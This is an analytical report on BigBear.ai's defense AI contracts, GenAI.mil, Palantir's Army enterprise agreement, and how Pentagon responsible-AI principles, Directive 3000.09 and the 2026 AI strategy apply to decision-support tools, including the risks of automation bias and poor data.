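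*Successful Collaboration in Action* (2026), a video from DVIDS, the military's media service, reports that by March 2026 Army teams had "just wrapped up solution planning" for a core part of GFIM. That part models changes to the Army's structure, which is much the same job the 2021 prototypes did. The video doesn't name a supplier, and there is no public sign that BigBear.ai won the new contract or that the Army kept any of the company's software.

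### The Pentagon's AI office and two smaller tools

BigBear.ai has routes into the Pentagon besides the Army. One is the CDAO, which the Pentagon created in 2022 by merging several data, software and AI offices. Since August 2025 the CDAO has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

The CDAO sets AI policy, runs its own projects and buys tools for other parts of the department. It awarded Palantir $19.6 million in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026). It also leads work to connect the services' command systems, for which the Pentagon requested $222.9 million that year, according to HigherGov's *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities*.

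The CDAO also set up Tradewinds, an online marketplace for AI and data products. A company submits a short video about its product, and reviewers decide whether the product is "awardable". If they approve it, any Defense Department office can negotiate a purchase without another competition, which makes a sale quicker. Companies like to announce this status, but an awardable product may have no buyers.

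BigBear.ai's clearest sale to the CDAO was a prototype called VANE (Virtual Anticipation Network), announced in early 2025. Its models analyze potential adversaries' news media to help officials assess geopolitical risk. The announcement gave no contract value. There is no public record of anyone using VANE in regular work, or of a fair test, which would compare its forecasts with what later happened.

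ORION, a force-management platform for the Joint Staff, looks more established. The Joint Staff supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and helps decide which units go to which commands. In March 2025, BigBear.ai announced a sole-source contract worth $13.2 million over three and a half years to maintain and improve ORION. A customer that pays for maintenance normally has people using the tool, although how many is not public. At full value, the contract would bring in about $3.8 million a year, close to the total the Army obligated under the GFIM production contract.

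### Ask Sage and GenAI.mil

Ask Sage, which BigBear.ai bought at the end of 2025, reached users much faster than GFIM, partly because it already had permission to run on government networks. A cloud service needs a security authorization before an agency can put sensitive data into it. FedRAMP is the government-wide program for this, and its "High" level covers unclassified data whose loss could do severe harm. The Pentagon adds its own impact levels. Level 5 (IL5) covers sensitive unclassified data, including data in national security systems, and level 6 (IL6) covers data classified up to Secret. Top Secret systems need separate approval. An authorization is about protecting data and isn't evidence that a model's answers are right.

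Ask Sage describes its platform as authorized at all of these levels. The Army began offering it as the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace in May 2025, under a five-year IDIQ contract with a $49 million ceiling. Staff could use it free for 30 days. After that, their offices had to obtain tokens, the prepaid units Ask Sage uses to bill for usage.

Garciga said about 19,000 people joined in less than 45 days (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion*, 2025). Some presumably came for the free trial. In June the CDAO paid for a wider rollout to the military's regional and functional commands, the Joint Staff and the defense secretary's office under a one-year, $10 million contract.

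*Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (U.S. Army, 2025) reports the Army's main example of a benefit, which is that the service used the tool to update 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week. At ten minutes each, one person would have needed 50,000 hours, which the article converts to 5.7 years. That assumes working day and night, and at 2,000 hours a year it would take 25 years. The benefit is hard to judge because the article gives no error rate and does not mention how many descriptions anyone checked. The Army also had the platform write the article from prompts.

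On 9 December 2025, a month after BigBear.ai agreed to buy Ask Sage, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gives the department's three million personnel direct access to commercial language models, starting with Google's Gemini. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered them to use the platform. By February 2026 the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps had adopted it as their preferred generative AI platform, according to *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* (Harper, 2026).

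Koppelman and Spendley argue in *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?* that this wiped out much of what BigBear.ai had paid for. Ask Sage sells access to several companies' models on a secure government platform, and the Pentagon was now offering something similar at no charge to the user. The Navy had even made GenAI.mil mandatory. Koppelman and Spendley write for Hunterbrook Media, whose affiliated fund had bet that BigBear.ai's share price would fall, so they had a reason to make the case sound strong. But Harper separately reported the five services' decisions, so the main facts do not depend on Koppelman and Spendley.

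The comparison of users is less convincing. GenAI.mil had 1.1 million "unique users", about 11 times as many as Ask Sage, but a unique user may have tried the platform only once, and people were all but ordered to try it. Neither figure shows how many people use a platform every week or how many offices would pay for it.

Koppelman and Spendley also set out most of the case for Ask Sage's survival. It can run on classified networks, while GenAI.mil was limited to IL5 around its launch. A version called Ask Sage Edge works in places with poor connections or none, such as forward bases. The Army also chose to keep its existing AI tools when it adopted GenAI.mil. Ask Sage has since added agencies outside the Pentagon, where GenAI.mil is no substitute because it serves Defense Department personnel.

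These points protect some parts of Ask Sage's business better than others. Civilian agencies and disconnected sites look fairly safe from GenAI.mil. The advantage on classified networks will last only until the Pentagon puts its own platform there. The Army's decision keeps Ask Sage available, but offices still have to pay for tokens when they have a free alternative. The CDAO's $10 million contract looks most exposed. It was due to expire around June 2026, and the headquarters and commands it covered now have GenAI.mil.

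### Palantir's route

Unlike BigBear.ai, Palantir has moved beyond individual contracts. On 31 July 2025 the Army signed an enterprise agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The agreement merged 75 existing contracts (U.S. Army, 2025). Palantir had been the main contractor on 15 of these, and the other 60 were related contracts. Any Army office can now order Palantir's software through the agreement, and other parts of the Pentagon may be able to as well.

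The $10 billion is a ceiling, as the $165 million for GFIM was, but orders followed under the Palantir agreement. Federal Compass' *Consolidated Enterprise Agreement for Palantir USG Inc's Commercial Solutions* records $414.1 million in obligations, nearly all from orders placed by the end of December 2025. That was about 4% of the ceiling, with about 4% of the ten-year term elapsed. The GFIM contract had used 2.4% of its ceiling when it ended, a tenth of the way through its announced term.

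A single order in November made up $252.5 million of Palantir's figure, so five months is too short to establish a trend. Much of the money was also for existing business. Garciga said the Army would use the agreement to buy products it was already paying for, including Vantage, according to Nextgov's *The Army's giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (2025).

The Army has signed similar agreements with Salesforce, Anduril and Appian, BigBear.ai's former partner on GFIM. When the Army announced Anduril's agreement, it cited the end of "pass-through charges on subcontracts", the markup that a main contractor adds when it resells another company's product. That is bad news for companies that assemble other firms' software into systems. They can still sell the labor, but the Army can buy the software directly. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025)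 reports that the Army also canceled a planned $10 billion software-development contract four months before the Palantir deal. BigBear.ai's closest equivalent to an enterprise agreement is the Army's $49 million contract for Ask Sage.

Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, has gone further still. Its contract ceiling had reached nearly $1.3 billion by May 2025. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make it a program of record by the end of September and to put the CDAO in charge of it. The Army could drop BigBear.ai and keep GFIM because several companies could build it. The Pentagon would find it much harder to keep the Maven Smart System without Palantir, since the order covers that company's own product.

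## What responsible AI guidance asks of decision-support tools

A tool can become a program of record, or lose its contract, without any public evidence of how well it works. Since 2020 the Department of Defense has had "responsible AI" guidance on the quality and safety of its AI. This guidance includes principles, internal requirements and contract terms, which differ in what they can require of a supplier such as BigBear.ai.

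A principle states a quality the department wants, such as reliability. An internal requirement obliges officials to act on that principle, for example by testing a tool before soldiers use it. A contract term binds the supplier, which can lose money by breaking it.

If the Army wants reliable forecasts of which brigades will be ready, an internal requirement might make the program office compare last year's forecasts with what happened. A contract term might require BigBear.ai to supply the data for that comparison, and to fix the tool at its own expense if the forecasts were wrong about more than one brigade in ten. Without that term, the Army could still find the errors, but on an hourly contract it would probably pay BigBear.ai to correct them.

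### Principles, pathway and toolkit

The defense secretary adopted five ethical principles in February 2020 for all of the Department of Defense's AI, in combat and in the office. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) restates them. The last column of the table below applies each principle to the readiness forecast.

| Principle | What the department commits to | What it could mean for a readiness forecast |
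|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgment and remain responsible for the AI | A named officer chooses the brigade and answers for the choice |
| Equitable | Deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias | Forecasts are as accurate for reserve units as for active ones |
| Traceable | Staff understand the technology and can audit its data and methods | A planner can see which records lowered a brigade's score |
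| Reliable | Well-defined uses, with testing throughout the tool's life | The Army tests the tool again after changing how it records repairs |
| Governable | Staff can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off | Planners can turn the tool off and still do their work |

None of these principles sets an error rate or a deadline. The 2023 directive told the CDAO and the under secretary for research and engineering to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for them, so the department evidently thought it still had too few such requirements three years after adopting the principles.

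The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, from June 2022, mainly gives Pentagon offices internal tasks, such as training staff and improving test methods. One task was to write standard contract language on matters such as independent government testing. That language would have turned some of the principles into contract terms, but the pathway itself binds officials, not suppliers.

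The CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, released in November 2023, is a voluntary set of worksheets and software tools that helps a project team identify risks, decide how to measure them and record what it did. It is mandatory only if a program office requires it, and it binds contractors only if the office writes it into the contract.

In June 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *DOD Needs Department-Wide Guidance to Inform Acquisitions* that many parts of the department were already buying AI without department-wide guidance on how to do so. The auditors had asked 13 private companies how they buy AI, and recommended that the CDAO write such guidance and that the services then write their own. At the time, a program office considering BigBear.ai's software had five principles to follow but little help turning them into contract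 terms.

### Two cases under Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 is the department's most detailed internal requirement on military AI, but it covers only weapon systems. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval, but the services must still test them realistically, train their operators and check that they are lawful.

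The directive expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover a tool that forecasts which Army units will be ready, however serious the consequences of an error. If a brigade goes to war without enough working vehicles because of a bad forecast, soldiers may die, but the tool has not selected or engaged a target.

A tool that ranks targets is harder to classify. Suppose software at a headquarters combines drone video with intercepted radio signals and lists 40 possible targets in order of importance. The commander picks three, and aircraft strike them. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes systems that point out potential targets to operators or prioritize selected ones, as long as an operator decides which to engage. If the software is part of a weapon system, the testing and training requirements apply.

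But the software may not be part of a weapon system. The directive uses the definition in the department's military dictionary, which covers weapons together with the equipment, people and services they need to be self-sufficient. That definition fits a missile launcher and its radar much better than it fits a program on a headquarters server that might send targets to any of a dozen units. A program office could reasonably argue either way, and its answer would decide whether the directive's testing rules apply, even though the software would do the same job in both cases. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that even the central terms are in dispute.

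| Rule | Readiness forecast | Target ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Five principles and 2022 pathway | Apply | Apply |
| Directive 3000.09: testing, training and legal review | Do not apply | Apply if the tool is part of a weapon system |
| Directive 3000.09: approval by senior officials | Does not apply | Does not apply while a person selects the targets |
| Law of war | Little direct bearing | Governs any strike |

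BigBear.ai's readiness software belongs in the middle column. ConductorOS could move to the last column because it runs AI models on sensor data close to the fighting. If a customer used it to find targets for a weapon, the directive could apply to the combined system.

### What changed in January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" on 9 January 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). The strategy requires models to give "objectively truthful" answers, free of ideological tuning, and to come without usage policies that limit lawful military applications. In a speech three days later, quoted in Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), he described responsible AI as truthful capabilities "employed securely and within the laws". Neither statement requires a tool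 to be traceable or easy to switch off.

Much of the strategy is about speed. Hegseth set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader who reports progress every month and had six months to give a first demonstration:

- Swarm Forge tries out new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management and decision support.
- Ender's Foundry builds better simulations.
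- Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence into weapons within hours.
- Project Grant is about deterrence, though its description is too vague to show what it will produce.
- GenAI.mil gives all personnel access to commercial models.
- Enterprise Agents automates office work.

Agent Network is the project most relevant to decision support. Its scope runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so it covers both planning tools like BigBear.ai's and tools that help choose targets. Hegseth also wants GenAI.mil to run at all classification levels, which would end Ask Sage's advantage on classified networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put AI on its classified networks, according to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*.

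Hegseth also told the CDAO to get the newest models to users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". A multi-model platform such as Ask Sage should be well placed to meet that criterion. But if an office spends two months checking how well one model summarizes maintenance reports, a newer model may have replaced it by then, and the results won't necessarily hold for the replacement.

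A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute, and Hegseth lists testing and security authorization among the areas where "blockers" need to be removed. The principles, the pathway and Directive 3000.09 are all department policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive any of them. It cannot waive the law of war or an act of Congress.

Hegseth canceled none of the earlier guidance by name. He told the CDAO to make sure that all of it "aligns with" the strategy, which leaves the principles, pathway and toolkit formally in place but open to revision. Tan was still discussing the directive's definitions as current policy in July 2026. The "equitable" principle looks most vulnerable, because Hegseth opens his section on responsible AI by rejecting diversity, equity and inclusion. But much of what the principle covers is unrelated to ideology. For example, a forecast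 that is less accurate for reserve units because their records are incomplete has an unintended bias, which the Army would want to correct even if the principle were renamed.

### "Any lawful use" and other contract terms

The strategy gave officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language stops a supplier from using its own policies to forbid lawful uses. The Pentagon had not published the wording when Inside Government Contracts wrote about it in February, but the May agreements were for "lawful operational purposes", a similar phrase.

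An article in Lawfare traces the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to this instruction. Anthropic wanted to keep some limits on how the military used Claude. It lost a $200 million contract, and in March 2026 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon's attempt to label it a supply-chain risk. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) describes a brief in which 17 former officials warned that a later appeals court ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

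A use can be lawful even if the tool isn't good enough for it. For example, it is lawful to ask a language model to rank supply routes even if nobody has tested whether it can. A supplier's usage policy sometimes reflects the limits of what the supplier has tested, and without the policy the customer has to find those limits itself. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the strategy, similarly argues that the term moves responsibility for managing risk to the government.

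The term matters to BigBear.ai mainly because of Ask Sage, which sells access to models that other companies control. If one of those companies refused the term, Ask Sage might have to drop its models, but it could offer another company's. Civilian agencies are moving toward similar terms. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which runs many of these agencies' shared contracts, issued an AI contract clause on 1 October 2026 for immediate use. An earlier draft made contractors responsible for their model providers' compliance, according to Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors*. If the final clause kept that requirement, Ask Sage could be liable for the conduct of companies many times its size.

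The Pentagon's clearest recent step in turning AI principles into contract terms concerns political neutrality. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, sent its buyers templates for applying the order, including language for solicitations and contracts. Buyers may adapt the wording, but they must get enough information from the supplier to judge whether a model complies. The guidance accepts that companies further from the original developer will have less information to give, and Ask Sage is such a company. The templates do not cover readiness forecasts that use no language model, even if those forecasts are inaccurate.

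Congress has added requirements that the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act requires a risk-based framework for the security of AI that the Pentagon buys. Courtney's paper for program managers, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, compares the act's binding requirements with Hegseth's deadlines, both of which the managers have to meet.

The act for fiscal 2027 may add more. The House had passed its version by mid-October 2026, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A separate Senate bill would require new reporting on large AI contractors but make the guidance for them voluntary (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). That bill would probably affect the big model developers more than BigBear.ai.

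### How decision support goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily. It weakens the usual reassurance that a person, not the decision-support tool, makes the final choice.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares two air-defense systems. In 2003, the Army's Patriot units shot down a British and a US Navy aircraft in Iraq, killing three people. The Navy's Aegis system used broadly similar automation, but the Navy trained crews differently and gave them more control over it. The paper concludes that an organization's training and doctrine affect how much its operators over-trust a machine.

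Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested the same tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to over-rely on it, while those with none were slightly averse to it. The participants were members of the public, so trained officers may behave differently. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a short introductory course is enough.

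Time pressure probably makes this worse. Court filings from June 2026 show that the Maven Smart System, with a version of xAI's Grok model, supported strikes on 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. That is an average of about one target every three minutes. Many teams work at once and planners prepare some targets well in advance, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each decision.

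Bad data is probably the main problem for readiness software. Wong and Gerras (2015), of the US Army War College, found in *Lying to Ourselves* that officers routinely certified training their units had not completed, because the Army required more training than anyone had time for. A model trained on such records will forecast what units are likely to report, which may be better than their true condition. Comparing its forecasts with later reports would not reveal the error.

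A tool can also fail because people use it outside the conditions in which it was tested. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner et al., 2025), also published by CSET, urges commanders to define what a system is for and to train operators to recognize its limits. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose rate fell below 30% in snow. Those figures predate the newest models. A readiness forecast built on peacetime rotations might similarly overestimate every brigade's readiness in a major war, when all of them would need spare parts at once.

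### Speed or testing first

Hegseth argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". There is evidence that delay has drawbacks. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Probasco reports that about 20 people in an Army corps using Maven could match the targeting work of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Staff without such tools also make mistakes, so it is fairer to compare the tools with current methods than with perfection. A language model may also become obsolete before a year-long test of it ends.

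BigBear.ai's experience adds little to this case. GFIM ran years late, but there is no public evidence that AI reviews were the cause.

The reply is that faults remain even when nobody looks for them, and do more harm once troops depend on a tool. *Governance as a “Blocker”* objects that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into "a negotiable exception". A quick review can expose faults without ending a project. In September 2025, an internal Army memo rated a prototype for a new battlefield network, built by a team led by Anduril that included Palantir, "very high risk" because the Army could not control which users saw what or confirm that the software was secure. The Army later said it had dealt with the problems within weeks, and the project continued.

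The argument about delay is therefore stronger against long approval queues than against testing. Testing a readiness forecast need not delay anything, because planners could run the tool alongside their existing method for six months and count which was right more often. A target-ranking tool is harder to test because an enemy will try to deceive it.

### What BigBear.ai's record contains

The best public evidence of testing for BigBear.ai's products is probably in face recognition, where the National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes comparative results. Trueface, which Pangiam bought in 2021, had submitted its algorithms. Those tests don't measure the accuracy of readiness forecasts.

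There is less evidence for decision support. GFIM passed user acceptance testing, which does not show that its forecasts are accurate. BigBear.ai's *Form 10-K* describes ConductorOS as "central" to Talisman Sabre, a large 2025 exercise with Australian and other allied forces, but gives no results. It cites "rigorous security vetting" for Ask Sage, but that vetting concerns data protection. It also credits the company's identity software with "unmatched accuracy" without giving an error rate beside the claim.

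The same filing presents the January strategy as part of the company's market and describes it as "prioritizing innovation over state ethics mandates". A supplier tells investors this when it expects to benefit from faster buying, and the description does not show how carefully BigBear.ai tests its products.

The contracts might include more detail, but procurement databases mostly record sums and dates and omit terms on testing or error rates. Prototype agreements vary even more. Under an OTA, as Lawfare notes, "the guardrails are whatever the parties negotiate".

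These tools may have been reviewed without the results being made public. Test reports usually belong to the customer, which may classify them or restrict their release, and a team that completes the voluntary toolkit has no general duty to publish its answers. The memo on Anduril's prototype became public only through the press. Little is public even about the review of weapons that need senior approval. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional report, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through that review. When asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official said he could not comment "on individual weapons systems". A forecasting tool needs no such approval and attracts far less outside attention, so a review of one could easily take place without the public learning of it.
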